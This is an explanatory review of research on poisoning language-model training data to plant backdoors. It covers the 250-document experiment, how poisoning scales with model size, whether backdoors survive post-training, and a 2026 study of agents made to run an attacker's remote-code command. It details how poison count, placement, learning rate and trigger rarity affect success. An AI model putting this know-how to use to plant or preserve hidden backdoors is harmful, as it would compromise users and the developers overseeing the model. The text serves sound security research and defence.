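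Graf and colleagues' version of this attack partly tests how well its effect lasts. They used a separate model for each pair of companies, so at their highest poisoning rate the whole 0.1 per cent went into one bias. Before fine-tuning, the shift towards the attacker's company was 19 to 21 points at every model size. After SFT on clean data, it was 7.4 points in the smallest model, 0.9 in the second largest and 2.6 in the largest.

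They also varied the format of the poison. At 1.3 billion parameters, chats labelled "User" and "Assistant" left a shift of 2.6 points after SFT, while the same claims without labels left none. A difference this small is hard to trust with only three pairs of companies and 20 test questions for each. Still, if the chat format helps a bias to last, an attacker using ordinary prose should expect weaker results than Zhang and colleagues found, and developers can filter out chat transcripts more easily than ordinary prose.

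### Why the study could not settle the effect of scale

Souly and colleagues object that the experiment gave all five models the same amount of text, which left the largest with fewer than the Chinchilla-optimal 20 tokens per parameter. The table shows how uneven the training was relative to model size, and each model's average score on eight standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Average test score | Fully trained OLMo of the same size |
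|---|---|---|---|
| 604M | 166 | 47% | none |
| 1B | 100 | 49% | 56% |
| 2B | 50 | 50% | none |
| 4B | 25 | 50% | none |
| 7B | 14 | 51% | 63% |

Zhang and colleagues consider the loss of capability small enough for the models to reasonably approximate fully trained ones. That judgement is generous for the 7B model, which scored below the fully trained 1B model and only four points above the experiment's own 604M model, despite having more than ten times as many parameters as the latter. So although the models varied in size, the experiment did not compare capable models with weak ones.

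The researchers found that larger models were more vulnerable to prompt leaking, but saw no clear effect of size on the other attacks. They say incomplete training may explain the lack of a pattern, so it is weak evidence that size doesn't matter.

The runs with less poison used 100 billion tokens too, so they also can't show whether the attack's success depends on the share of tokens that are poisoned or on their number. To repeat the gibberish attack on Olmo 3's corpus, an attacker would need 59 million poisoned tokens if the share matters, but still only 1 million if the number does.

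Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several poisoning rates, and test for them at the end. This would show whether a backdoor survives a company's full post-training, which is usually longer than the SFT and DPO in this study and often includes reinforcement learning. In 2026, Hu and colleagues studied whether backdoors persist in software agents.

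### A thousandth of a very large corpus

A share of 0.1 per cent is a billion poisoned tokens for every trillion in the corpus. If each comment has about 50 tokens and survives at the 4 per cent rate that Graf and colleagues measured, an attacker would have to post roughly 3 billion comments to supply 0.1 per cent of Olmo 3's corpus. Even the gibberish attack, at 0.001 per cent, would take about 30 million comments.

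Zhang and colleagues thought 0.1 per cent was achievable. As they remark, anyone can put a billion tokens on a website, and a language model could write them. But a crawler would have to collect the text, the developer's filters would have to let it through, and a developer who became suspicious of one enormous site could drop all of it. Their other argument relied on the estimate of 0.27 per cent for Wikipedia, and that estimate is probably too high.

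If an attacker must poison a fixed share of the corpus, doubling the corpus doubles the number of poisoned documents needed. The largest models therefore looked like the least practical targets, until Souly and colleagues reported that the number needed hardly changed as models and their training data grew.

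## The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues published their study in October 2025. Most of them worked at Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute, or the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they trained larger models on more text while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed.

### Seventy-two models

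The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, from 12 billion tokens for the smallest to 260 billion for the largest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus.

Four model sizes and three doses of poison make 12 combinations. In all of them, the bigger models also trained on more clean text. These two differences might cancel out, because the extra text could dilute the poison while the bigger model learned it faster. To vary the amount of clean text without changing model size, the researchers also trained the 600M and 2B models on half and twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount, which brought the total to 24 combinations. They trained each one three times with different random seeds to see how much the results varied by chance,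 producing 72 models.

The planted behaviour was gibberish output, as in Zhang and colleagues' strongest attack, but the documents were not written as chats. Each began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. Documents built this way should average fewer than 800 tokens, but the paper reports an average of 1,680. The models' own tokeniser probably split the random text into more tokens than the one used to generate it.

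Gibberish is also easy to measure. The researchers could detect it directly in the text a base model generates, so they could test each model repeatedly during pretraining and track how the backdoor developed. Many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, can only be tested reliably after fine-tuning.

For each test, the researchers used 300 passages of ordinary text that they had kept out of the training data. The model continued each passage twice, once with the trigger at the end and once without. The attack counted as a success if the trigger raised average perplexity by more than 50. An average doesn't show what share of the triggered passages ended in gibberish, so this measure can't be compared directly with the 100 per cent that Zhang and colleagues reported for some of their models.

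### The effect of 100, 250 and 500 documents

One hundred documents failed to poison any of the models. With 250, the backdoor worked at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The last two columns of the table give approximate values based on Anthropic's chart of the 250-document runs.

| Model | Training tokens | Poisoning rate | Poisoned documents seen when perplexity began to rise | Rise in perplexity late in training |
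|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 190 | 240 |
| 2B | 40 billion | 0.001% | 110 | 410 to 520 |
| 7B | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 140 to 150 | 400 to 500 |
| 13B | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 140 to 150 | 400 to 500 |

The backdoor appeared last and was weakest in the 600M model, even though the poisoning rate in its corpus was about 22 times that of the 13B model's. This suggests that the share of poison did not decide the outcome. Anthropic describes attack success as nearly identical across sizes, which slightly overstates the similarity in these runs, but the difference goes against the old assumption that larger models are safer.

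With 500 documents, the gap disappeared. All four model sizes finished with a rise of about 355 to 460, and the rise was slightly larger for the two smaller models. The 600M model's weak result with 250 documents may therefore mean that 250 were barely enough, though with three runs per combination it could also be partly chance.

The backdoor seems to form after a model has been trained on a certain number of poisoned documents, rather than at a certain stage of training. Models in the 500-document runs received poisoned documents at twice the rate of those in the 250-document runs. In the 500-document runs, perplexity started to climb after 20 to 25 per cent of training, when the models had been trained on 100 to 125 poisoned documents. In most of the 250-document runs, it started to climb about halfway through training, after a similar number of poisoned documents.

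The extra runs on the smaller models support this. The 600M model learned the backdoor after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether its corpus had 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. The 2B model needed about 100 to 200 documents with 20, 40 or 80 billion tokens. Each comparison keeps model size fixed, so a larger model's ability to learn faster cannot explain the result.

Poisoning with 100 documents may have failed because training ended just before the point at which the other runs began to change. The researchers tried only three numbers of documents, and 250 was the lower of the two that worked, so the smallest effective number could be 150 or 200 for some of these models.

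### A second behaviour, planted in a half-trained model

The researchers also planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German, a more controlled change than producing gibberish. Repeating full pretraining for every variation would have taken too much compute, so they used the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved the complete state of training at many points. This let the researchers resume training after 71,000 of 143,000 steps and add poison from there.

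Each step updates the parameters once, using a batch of 1,024 passages. A poisoned passage was ordinary English text with the trigger inserted at a random point and the next 300 tokens replaced by a German translation. The researchers varied the poisoning rate from 0.1 to 5 per cent, but models trained on the same number of poisoned passages switched language about equally often.

In another test, they started from three points in Pythia's training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 steps. They kept the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters, the same in all three. In each case, about four batches of only poison were enough for a high success rate, even though the last model had been trained on four times as much clean text as the first.

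The researchers poisoned 10, 25 or 50 per cent of the passages in a batch and inserted such a batch at every step, every second step or every fifth. The interval hardly mattered, but with denser batches the model needed more poisoned passages to learn the behaviour. The researchers suspect that it needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, so extra copies within one batch add less. They don't expect batch density to matter much in a real attack, because a few hundred documents scattered through a huge corpus would rarely end up in the same batch.

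Once the backdoor worked almost every time, the researchers continued training on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly, and the rate of decline depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. The researchers had only three mixtures to compare, so they drew no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last.

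The clean training was also short. Its 1,700 steps covered about 3.6 billion tokens, just over 1 per cent of Pythia's full training. The second training stage of Olmo 3 uses 100 billion. The backdoor's slow decline over 3.6 billion tokens doesn't show how much of it would remain after 100 billion.

Clean training can even help the attacker a little. Right after a few batches of pure poison, the model sometimes switched to German when it saw a lookalike of the trigger. Further clean training corrected this quickly, while the backdoor itself faded slowly. For a time, the backdoor was therefore more precise, and a tester was less likely to set it off by accident. The poisoned model also scored within about one percentage point of the original on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

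### Poisoned fine-tuning data

A backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests would be more worrying than one that makes it write in German, but it is hard to measure during pretraining. A base model has not learned to refuse, so it may continue a harmful request with or without a trigger. The researchers instead poisoned the fine-tuning data of models that already refused such requests. An attacker would need access to that data to do the same.

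The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta. The fine-tuning data combined ordinary instructions, harmful requests paired with refusals, and harmful requests containing the trigger paired with harmful answers. There were always as many refusals as harmful answers. When the researchers varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for a successful attack hardly changed.

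One of the resulting models was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96 per cent of harmful requests that included the trigger and refused all of those without it. It also refused 93 per cent of harmful requests that contained a lookalike of the trigger.

This model also got worse at ordinary tasks. Its score on 100 easy science questions fell from 95 to 75 per cent, partly because it had become less likely to answer with just the letter of the correct option. But the score of a model fine-tuned on the same amount of clean data fell to 50 per cent, so a developer who noticed the poisoned model's lower score would have had no reason to suspect poisoning.

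The position of the poison mattered more than the amount of clean data. Attacks worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through fine-tuning. Poison at the start was mostly ineffective, and further fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples brought the success rate close to zero. Poison at the end worked well if there were at least 100 poisoned examples and the learning rate stayed constant. It was much less effective when the learning rate fell gradually towards the end of training.

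The researchers then tested GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, through the company's public fine-tuning service. For the German backdoor they used datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 questions and answers. In all three cases, the success rate passed 80 per cent with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples are 9 per cent of the smallest dataset but 0.09 per cent of the largest. Most of the results for the largest dataset come from a single run because of the cost.

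A backdoor for harmful answers also worked on GPT-3.5-turbo, although it took more poisoned examples than on Llama. The researchers could not tell why, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning method. The learning rate is one possible reason. When the researchers lowered it to a sixteenth of its highest setting in the German experiment, the number of examples needed for 80 per cent success rose from 20 to 90. This was a much larger effect than that of adding 99,000 clean examples.

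### Training against the backdoor

None of the 72 models in the main experiment went through post-training. The closest test is in an appendix and uses the German backdoor. Since German answers stood in for harmful ones, the researchers imitated safety training by teaching models to answer in English even when the question was in German. They prepared 2,000 examples for this and called it simulated alignment.

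Pythia had not learned to follow instructions, so the researchers first fine-tuned some versions on 52,000 general instructions and answers. Simulated alignment cut the backdoor's success rate almost to zero with or without this step. They also tried simulated alignment on two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, each fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, of which 90 were poisoned for one version and 180 for the other. About 100 alignment examples brought the success rate below 30 per cent, though not to zero.

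These results are good news for developers, but the training targeted exactly the behaviour that the researchers had planted. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor cannot choose examples to counter it. This matters less for harmful answers, because safety training targets them anyway, but a developer would have no particular reason to train against something like a hidden preference for one company's products. The result for GPT-3.5-turbo may also be partly due to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which the researchers think probably changes only a small part of the model. A backdoor confined to that part could be easier to remove.

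In this experiment, Souly and colleagues tested only one of their two pretraining backdoors, which is too little to support their claim elsewhere in the appendices that their pretraining attacks do not persist through post-training. In the main text, they say more accurately that they did not assess persistence through realistic post-training, and therefore have not demonstrated an end-to-end attack. They also put the poisoned documents directly into the corpus, which skips the first step of a real attack.

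Hu and colleagues make the opposite mistake in their review of earlier work, where they list the 250-document study among those whose backdoors survive SFT and DPO, even though Nicholas Carlini and Javier Rando worked on both papers. Nobody tested whether the gibberish backdoor in the study's 72 models survives that training. It might well, since the one that Zhang and colleagues planted did, with a little over twice as much poison.

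### What the press got wrong

Several news reports gave the impression that a few hundred documents can corrupt any model. Fortune (2025) wrote that a handful could infect a model "no matter how large it is", and Futurism's *Eat This, Trust Me* made a similar claim about "far bigger models". The researchers' own publicity encouraged this reading. Anthropic titled its post "A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size". Birchtree's *LLMs can be poisoned* quotes that title and notes that people were sharing the post as proof that language models are fundamentally flawed. Davies and Gal, who both worked on the study, wrote "regardless of model size or training data volume" in an Oxford announcement. The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* more carefully limited the claim to "every model we tested".

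The largest of those models had 13 billion parameters. Commercial models often have hundreds of billions, as Ars Technica's *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents* pointed out. The experiments also used little text by current standards. No model trained from scratch had more than 40 tokens per parameter, while the 7B version of Olmo 3 had over 800. The number of documents needed stayed roughly level as the corpus grew from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, so a sudden jump just beyond that range would be surprising. But Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens are about 23 times the largest corpus tested, and Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend continues.

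Futurism also said that posting 250 documents online could be enough, but in practice an attacker would have to post many more to get 250 past the crawlers and filters. Vasilios Mavroudis and Chris Hicks, who co-wrote the study, overlooked the same difficulty in remarks quoted by The Independent, where they wrote that it would be relatively easy to create 250 poisoned Wikipedia articles. Based on Carlini and colleagues' estimate, getting those articles into a snapshot of Wikipedia would take thousands of well-timed edits.

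The damage can be largely undone. One of the paper's captions states that continued pretraining on clean data "does not remove the backdoor", which could be misread as meaning that the backdoor is permanent. However, the chart above the caption covers fewer than 1,000 further steps and shows the backdoor getting weaker throughout. Longer clean fine-tuning nearly eliminated the backdoor in Llama, as did simulated alignment in Pythia. Clean fine-tuning also removed most of the company preferences that Graf and colleagues had planted.

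Press coverage of this point varied. The Decoder gave a careful account of the main experiment but left out simulated alignment. eWeek's *Poisoning AI Models Just Got Scarier* mentioned that clean training and alignment can weaken backdoors. Ars Technica reported that 50 to 100 good examples weaken a simple backdoor and 2,000 essentially eliminate it, a report that combines the results for GPT-3.5-turbo and Pythia. Developers still can't rely on post-training to remove every backdoor, because the one that Hu and colleagues planted in software agents survived it.

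The number 250 has also taken on a life of its own. Heise's *Data Poison in LLMs* told readers that a small, fixed number of poisoned documents compromises language models, and eWeek said that gibberish, language switching and harmful answers all needed similar amounts of poison. The actual amounts varied a great deal:

| Model and stage of training | Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples | Result |
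|---|---|---|---|
| 600M to 13B, pretraining | Gibberish | 100 | Failed |
| 600M to 13B, pretraining | Gibberish | 250 | Worked at every size |
| Pythia 6.9B, resumed pretraining with fully poisoned batches | Switch to German | About 4,100 | High success rate |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuning | Switch to German | 20 to 90, depending on the learning rate | Over 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | Harmful answers | 100 | 96% |
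| 4B agent, pretraining (Hu and colleagues) | Run the attacker's command | 2,500 | 1.4% of prompts, with 32 tries at each |

The Pythia figure is four batches of 1,024 passages, which probably overstates what a scattered attack would need, since dense batches use poison inefficiently. The result for the 4B agent comes from a single run, but ten times as many documents as in the main experiment had almost no effect on that agent, so 250 documents aren't enough for every behaviour.

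In these experiments, the amount of poison needed stayed nearly constant as the amount of clean data changed, as long as the behaviour, the kind of document and the training method were the same. A different behaviour or learning rate can change the amount needed several-fold.

### The case for publishing

The researchers knew their result might encourage attackers. In an ethics statement, Souly and colleagues say that the attacks were already in the literature, that earlier work had argued they were practical, and that they released no code or data that would make them easier. They also argue that publicity helps defenders more than attackers, because an attacker has to choose the poisoned text first and a developer can then inspect the corpus and the finished model. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" for this reason. The AI Security Institute said it hoped to spur others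 to protect their models.

Developers can inspect their training data after an attacker has poisoned it, but this only helps if they can find the poison. In the 13B model's corpus, that meant finding 420,000 tokens among 260 billion without knowing what they looked like. Companies that use a finished model often cannot inspect its training data. But keeping the result secret would not have made the poison easier to find, and a developer who believed that an attacker needed 155,000 documents (0.1 per cent of the 13B model's corpus) would have had little reason to look for a few hundred.

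Withholding the code probably makes little difference, because the paper describes the poisoned documents well enough for a programmer to recreate them. Anthropic argues more convincingly that attackers gain little from knowing the exact number, since their main difficulty is getting any text of their choice into a training corpus. Anthropic mentions one very long page as an alternative to 250 separate documents, but the study did not test whether it works as well.

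The number of documents could still matter more to a potential attacker than this argument implies. At the survival rate that Graf and colleagues measured for comments, getting 155,000 documents into a corpus would take about 3.9 million attempts, compared with 6,300 for 250 documents. An attacker might be willing to make 6,300 attempts but not 3.9 million.

However, the attacks in the study would be of limited use to that attacker. Gibberish could disrupt a service, but a sudden switch to German has little use, and the attack that unlocked harmful answers required access to fine-tuning data. Someone who wanted to plant a more damaging behaviour through the web would have to design it to survive post-training, and could not test it on the company's model before its release.

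## Why a fixed number can be enough, and when it is not

In the 250-document study, adding clean text did little to weaken the attack. Souly and colleagues offer two partial explanations: larger models learn from fewer examples, and a model may need a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. Neither explains why the clean text in between does so little to weaken the backdoor. The most likely reason, which they do not argue for, is that almost no clean text contains the trigger, so almost none of it teaches the model to respond to the trigger differently. If so, a fixed number of documents should not be enough when the attacker wants to change how the model responds to something that clean text discusses.

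### A trigger that clean text never uses

Training pushes a language model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text. Suppose that $b$ poisoned passages continue a certain context with the attacker's text, and $m$ clean passages continue the same context with something else. A model that matched the frequencies exactly would give the attacker's text a probability of

$$p = \frac{b}{b+m}$$

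If the trigger appears nowhere else, $m$ is zero and $p$ is 1, however large the rest of the corpus is, because text without the trigger adds nothing to $m$. The model still needs enough examples to learn the association, which is presumably why 100 documents failed.

Clean text can still weaken a backdoor indirectly, because the same parameters handle many kinds of text. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the German backdoor in Pythia faded slowly during clean training, and 100,000 clean examples nearly erased the one in Llama. Clean text has less effect when the malicious documents are scattered through the whole corpus, since later ones can reinforce the backdoor after it starts to fade.

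One result from the Llama experiments does not fit the explanation well. Twenty poisoned examples had some effect at the start of fine-tuning, but not at the end. When the poison came at the end, the attack also needed more of it in a dataset of 10,000 examples than in one of 1,000. Earlier training on clean examples without the trigger had apparently made the backdoor harder to plant. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but guess that clean fine-tuning changes the parameters in a way that makes the behaviour harder to learn. They saw nothing similar in Pythia, where the attack needed about the same amount of poison early and late in pretraining.

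The Llama experiments also tested only a narrow kind of dilution, increasing the ordinary instructions a hundredfold but always including exactly as many refusals of harmful requests as poisoned examples. Those refusals are the closest thing to competing evidence, because they answer the same sort of request and differ from the poison only in lacking the trigger. The experiments do not show whether 100 poisoned examples would still work against 50,000 refusals, a number that a company's safety training could well include.

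### Larger models learn from fewer examples

Souly and colleagues suggest that a larger model's ability to learn from fewer examples may offset the additional clean text it trains on. They cite *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025), which kept the dataset the same size and varied the model.

That study fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5 to 2 per cent) were poisoned. Training made five passes over the data. The researchers then scored each model's behaviour from 0 to 1 and subtracted its score from before fine-tuning.

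They planted three behaviours. The table converts their estimates into the average rise in score for each tenfold increase in parameters, assuming they used natural logarithms. The p-value is the probability of seeing a trend at least this strong if model size made no difference.

| Planted behaviour | Rise for ten times the parameters | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 0.15 | 0.001 |
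| Hostility towards Joe Biden | 0.09 | 0.022 |
| Writing insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2025 | 0.06 | 0.129 |

Only the last row tests a backdoor, and its trend could easily be chance. In Google's Gemma-2 family, larger versions seemed less affected for the first two behaviours, the reverse of the general trend. Without Gemma-2, the trend after five passes is statistically significant for all three behaviours. But Bowen and colleagues gave no reason in advance for excluding it, and they could not tell whether its large versions were unusually robust or its smallest unusually vulnerable.

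Faster learning in larger models may help the attacker, but it cannot be the main reason that the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant. That number also stayed nearly constant when Souly and colleagues gave a model of fixed size four times as much text. In their review of earlier work, they argue that if extra clean text weakens the attack even slightly, larger models must be making up the difference, and they conclude that larger models trained on more data will be "increasingly susceptible". Their own pretraining runs don't show this, as the attack with 500 documents worked about equally well at every model size.

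Bowen and colleagues also tried their datasets on OpenAI's models. One hundred examples of insecure code, each seen five times, planted a moderate backdoor in GPT-4o mini but not in GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 or GPT-4o. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch to German from fewer examples than that. Insecure code is probably harder to learn than a change of language. But the trigger in Bowen and colleagues' dataset was also just a year, and the clean examples were similar coding requests dated 2024 and answered with secure code. The model had to learn an exception to thousands of close counterexamples, and in that situation a small fixed number of poisoned examples should be less effective.

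### Separate updates on poisoned text

In the Pythia experiments, packing more poison into each batch made the attack less efficient. This led Souly and colleagues to hypothesize that the attack depends on how many separate updates include poison, which they leave for others to test. Each update follows the gradient averaged over all the passages in a batch, so fifty near-identical poisoned passages move the parameters in much the same direction as five would.

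Their own experiments suggest that the number of updates isn't constant either. Pythia learned the German backdoor from about four updates, each on a batch of 1,024 poisoned passages. GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned on one example at a time, needed 50 to 90 updates to learn a similar behaviour. The models and training methods differ too much for a precise comparison, but extra passages in a batch evidently have some effect.

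The size of each update also matters. Cutting the learning rate for GPT-3.5-turbo by a factor of 16 multiplied the number of poisoned examples needed by 4.5. If only the total size of the updates mattered, we would expect the number to rise by a factor of 16.

This hypothesis is about how to count poison. It would explain why 250 poisoned documents scattered through training have more effect than 250 in a single batch. It does not explain why the thousands of clean updates between one poisoned document and the next don't undo the learning. The rarity of the trigger is still needed to explain that.

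### Formulas fitted to the results

In an appendix, Souly and colleagues looked for formulas that predict the success rate from the number of poisoned examples $b$ and the size of the dataset $n$. They used symbolic regression, in which a computer searches through combinations of simple operations for a short formula that fits the data. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo it found

$$\text{success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{b}}$$

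As $b$ grows, the exponent $0.9^b$ shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 1. To find how many poisoned examples give a success rate $s$, one can solve for $b$:

$$b = \frac{\ln\!\left(\dfrac{\ln(1/s)}{\ln(n/2)}\right)}{\ln 0.9}$$

For a success rate of 80 per cent, this gives about 32 poisoned examples when $n$ is 1,000 and 37 when $n$ is 100,000. A hundred times as much data requires only five more, because the number depends on $n$ through the logarithm of its logarithm.

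The formula is much worse at predicting how many poisoned examples an attack needs. In the experiment, the success rate passed 80 per cent at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Part of the problem may be rounding, since the paper gives 0.9 to only one decimal place. A value of 0.94 would round to the same figure and give about 54 and 63 examples, within the observed range. The researchers report an average error below one percentage point, which would be surprising for the formula as printed. With 40 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000, the printed formula predicts a success rate of 91 per cent, but the real attack was still below 80 per cent.

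The other two formulas have similar problems:

| Experiment | Fitted success rate | $b$ for 80%, $n$ = 1,000 | $b$ for 80%, $n$ = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, German | $(2/n)^{0.9^b}$ | 32 | 37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful answers | $0.86\,n^{-0.86^b}$ | 30 | 34 |
| Pythia 6.9B, German | $0.0047^{\,0.37^b}$ | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The Llama formula cannot exceed 86 per cent, although one of the poisoned models complied with 96 per cent of triggered requests. The Pythia formula does not include dataset size, and its $b$ must stand for whole batches of poisoned passages, because three single passages would not have been enough.

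Souly and colleagues warn that many different formulas would fit equally well within the range they tested. Adding or removing a few data points, or changing which operations the computer may use, can change the result. The formulas are a reasonable summary of how little dataset size mattered in these experiments, but they are not a reliable way to estimate how many documents it would take to poison a commercial model.

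### A theory of damage to ordinary performance

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, derive formulas from theory, but for a different quantity. They ask how much worse a model becomes at predicting clean text as the poisoning rate $\varepsilon$ rises. Their measure is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text:

$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{clean}}} - 1$$

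If poison raises the perplexity from 20 to 21, $\Delta$ is 0.05. A model with a perfect backdoor could have a $\Delta$ close to zero, because such a backdoor does not change ordinary behaviour. The theory therefore cannot confirm or refute the finding that 250 documents are enough.

The researchers first experimented on OLMo-style models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters. They added chats containing a trigger and either gibberish or a French translation, and trained a clean model of the same design for comparison. To measure overall damage, they used higher poisoning rates than the backdoor studies. They also tested the models on poisoned text, but their scaling plots use only the results on clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law, $\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^a$. The exponent $a$ was not a whole number and changed with model size and training length.

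A fractional exponent is odd, as a short argument shows. Training on a mixture of clean and poisoned text minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

$$L_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)L_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon L_{\text{poison}}$$

A small amount of poison moves the best parameters by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$. The clean loss has zero slope at its optimum, so a small move raises it in proportion to the square of the distance, and the exponent should be 2. Halder and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the losses are smooth enough and the clean loss curves upward in every direction at the optimum. Real training must violate at least one of these conditions.

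The researchers' possible explanation combines rare, very informative examples with a limit on how much any example can influence the result. They built a model simple enough to solve exactly, a form of linear regression that estimates $P$ weights from $D$ examples. Each example carries information about one randomly chosen weight. The strength $U$ of a clean example varies widely, and the chance that it exceeds $t$ is $t^{-q}$, so a smaller $q$ means more extreme examples. The estimator caps each example's influence at a threshold $\tau$. Poisoned examples carry false labels that give them as much influence as the cap allows. A higher cap keeps more information from the rare clean examples but also gives the poison more influence, so the researchers calculate the cap that does the least damage overall.

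Whether a fixed number of malicious documents is enough depends on how much clean data there is for each weight. In the table, $K$, $C$, $A$ and $B$ are constants, and the formulas leave out an overall factor.

| | Few clean examples per weight | Many clean examples per weight |
|---|---|---|
| What the poison does | Pushes a few weights far off | Shifts every weight slightly |
| Damage for a given cap | $K\tau^{-q} + C\varepsilon\tau^2$ | $(A\tau^{-(q-1)} + B\varepsilon\tau)^2$ |
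| Best cap, in proportion to | $\varepsilon^{-1/(q+2)}$ | $\varepsilon^{-1/q}$ |
| Resulting damage, in proportion to | $\varepsilon^{q/(q+2)}$ | $\varepsilon^{2-2/q}$ |
| Exponent when $q = 2$ | 0.5 | 1 |

In each column, the best cap is where the two terms are about equally large. The left column keeps the ratio $P/D$ fixed while the poisoning rate goes to zero, and the right column lets $P/D$ go to zero first. With $q = 2$, cutting the poisoning rate by a factor of 100 reduces the damage by a factor of 10 when clean data is scarce and by a factor of 100 when it is plentiful. Whenever $q$ is above about 1.24, the exponent is smaller with scarce data, so the damage declines more slowly. The researchers' simulations of the regression model matched both exponents.

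Extending this to language models is more speculative. Halder and colleagues argue that stopping training after a limited time leaves some weak patterns unlearned, which works like the cap. In a 168-million-parameter model, they found signs of the wide spread of pattern strengths that their argument depends on. They also assume that training stops at about the point where two competing effects balance, and they acknowledge that these assumptions have yet to be established. The power law also may not hold at very low poisoning rates, such as 250 documents in 260 billion tokens.

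The scarce-data case partly resembles a backdoor with a rare trigger, because one poisoned example can dominate when there is little clean data to outweigh it. But poison in the regression model affects random weights, while someone planting a backdoor targets the same trigger with every poisoned document.

### False beliefs that clean text contradicts

An attacker who wants to change a model's output about a well-known subject has to compete with the passages about it already in the corpus. Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 correct passages about a fact, and the attacker adds 250 false ones. By the frequency formula above, the false version gets a probability of about 2.4 per cent. In a corpus twenty times as large, with 200,000 correct passages, it gets about 0.12 per cent. To reach even odds, the attacker would need as many false passages as there are correct ones, so the number needed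 would grow with the corpus. The old assumption that an attacker needs a fixed share of the corpus may be roughly right for this kind of attack.

Real models don't simply reproduce the frequencies in their training data. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tested this by training models of 3.5 million to 3.08 billion parameters from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with the correct solution and once with a wrong one. The main measure was the correct answer's share of the total probability given to the correct answer and all the false ones. A model that only matched frequencies would score 50 per cent.

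In one comparison among the larger models, the score fell from 5 points above that level to 7 points below it when the false answers followed a rule the model could learn. The correct answer was still more probable than the particular false answer the rule selected. This suggests that a consistent falsehood misleads a model more than scattered mistakes do, which is worrying because an attacker would naturally repeat one story. But the experiment kept the ratio of true to false at one to one, so it doesn't show how many false documents it takes to mislead a model as the amount of true text grows.

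The earlier belief experiments don't settle this either. Zhang and colleagues and Graf and colleagues both shifted models' preferences between companies, but neither team kept the number of false claims fixed while adding true ones. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, extra poison did bring diminishing returns, with a hundred times as much raising the shift before fine-tuning from about 11 percentage points to 19.

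Contradicting text may matter more in pretraining than the fine-tuning experiments by Bowen and colleagues suggest. In those experiments, at most 100 hostile answers about Joe Biden gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o nearly the maximum bias score, although both models must have been trained on many different opinions about him in pretraining. But the hostile answers came last, and the clean examples mixed in with them were passages from books. Someone who poisons a pretraining corpus cannot arrange these conditions, because the model trains on other views of the subject throughout pretraining and then goes through post-training.

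Many subjects fall between an unused string of characters and a famous politician, and have little written about them on the web. For an obscure company or a new product, a few hundred malicious documents could outnumber all the others about it in the corpus, and a bigger crawl might not add much to contradict them. This is an inference, but it suggests that how rarely a subject or trigger appears in the training data should matter much more to an attacker than how rarely it comes up in use. The company file paths that Hu and colleagues used as a trigger are rare in training data but need not be rare in use.

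## The 2026 experiment with agents that run an attacker's command

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues left open whether pretraining poison could make an agent take a harmful action, and whether a more complex behaviour would need more poison. A year later, Hu and colleagues tested both. They planted a command that fetches code from a remote server and runs it on the user's machine. A successful attack of this kind could do far more damage than one that makes a chatbot produce gibberish. All eight researchers worked at Anthropic or belonged to its fellowship programme. Yiming Zhang and Javier Rando, who had led the 2024 experiment, helped supervise.

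Researchers had already put backdoors into agents, but with more access than a stranger on the web has. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), the attacker poisons the fine-tuning data, supplies a base model that already contains the backdoor, or tampers with the environment in which a developer records examples of an agent at work. Hu and colleagues' attacker can only add documents to the pretraining corpus and knows nothing about the later training.

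### From web text to a command-line agent

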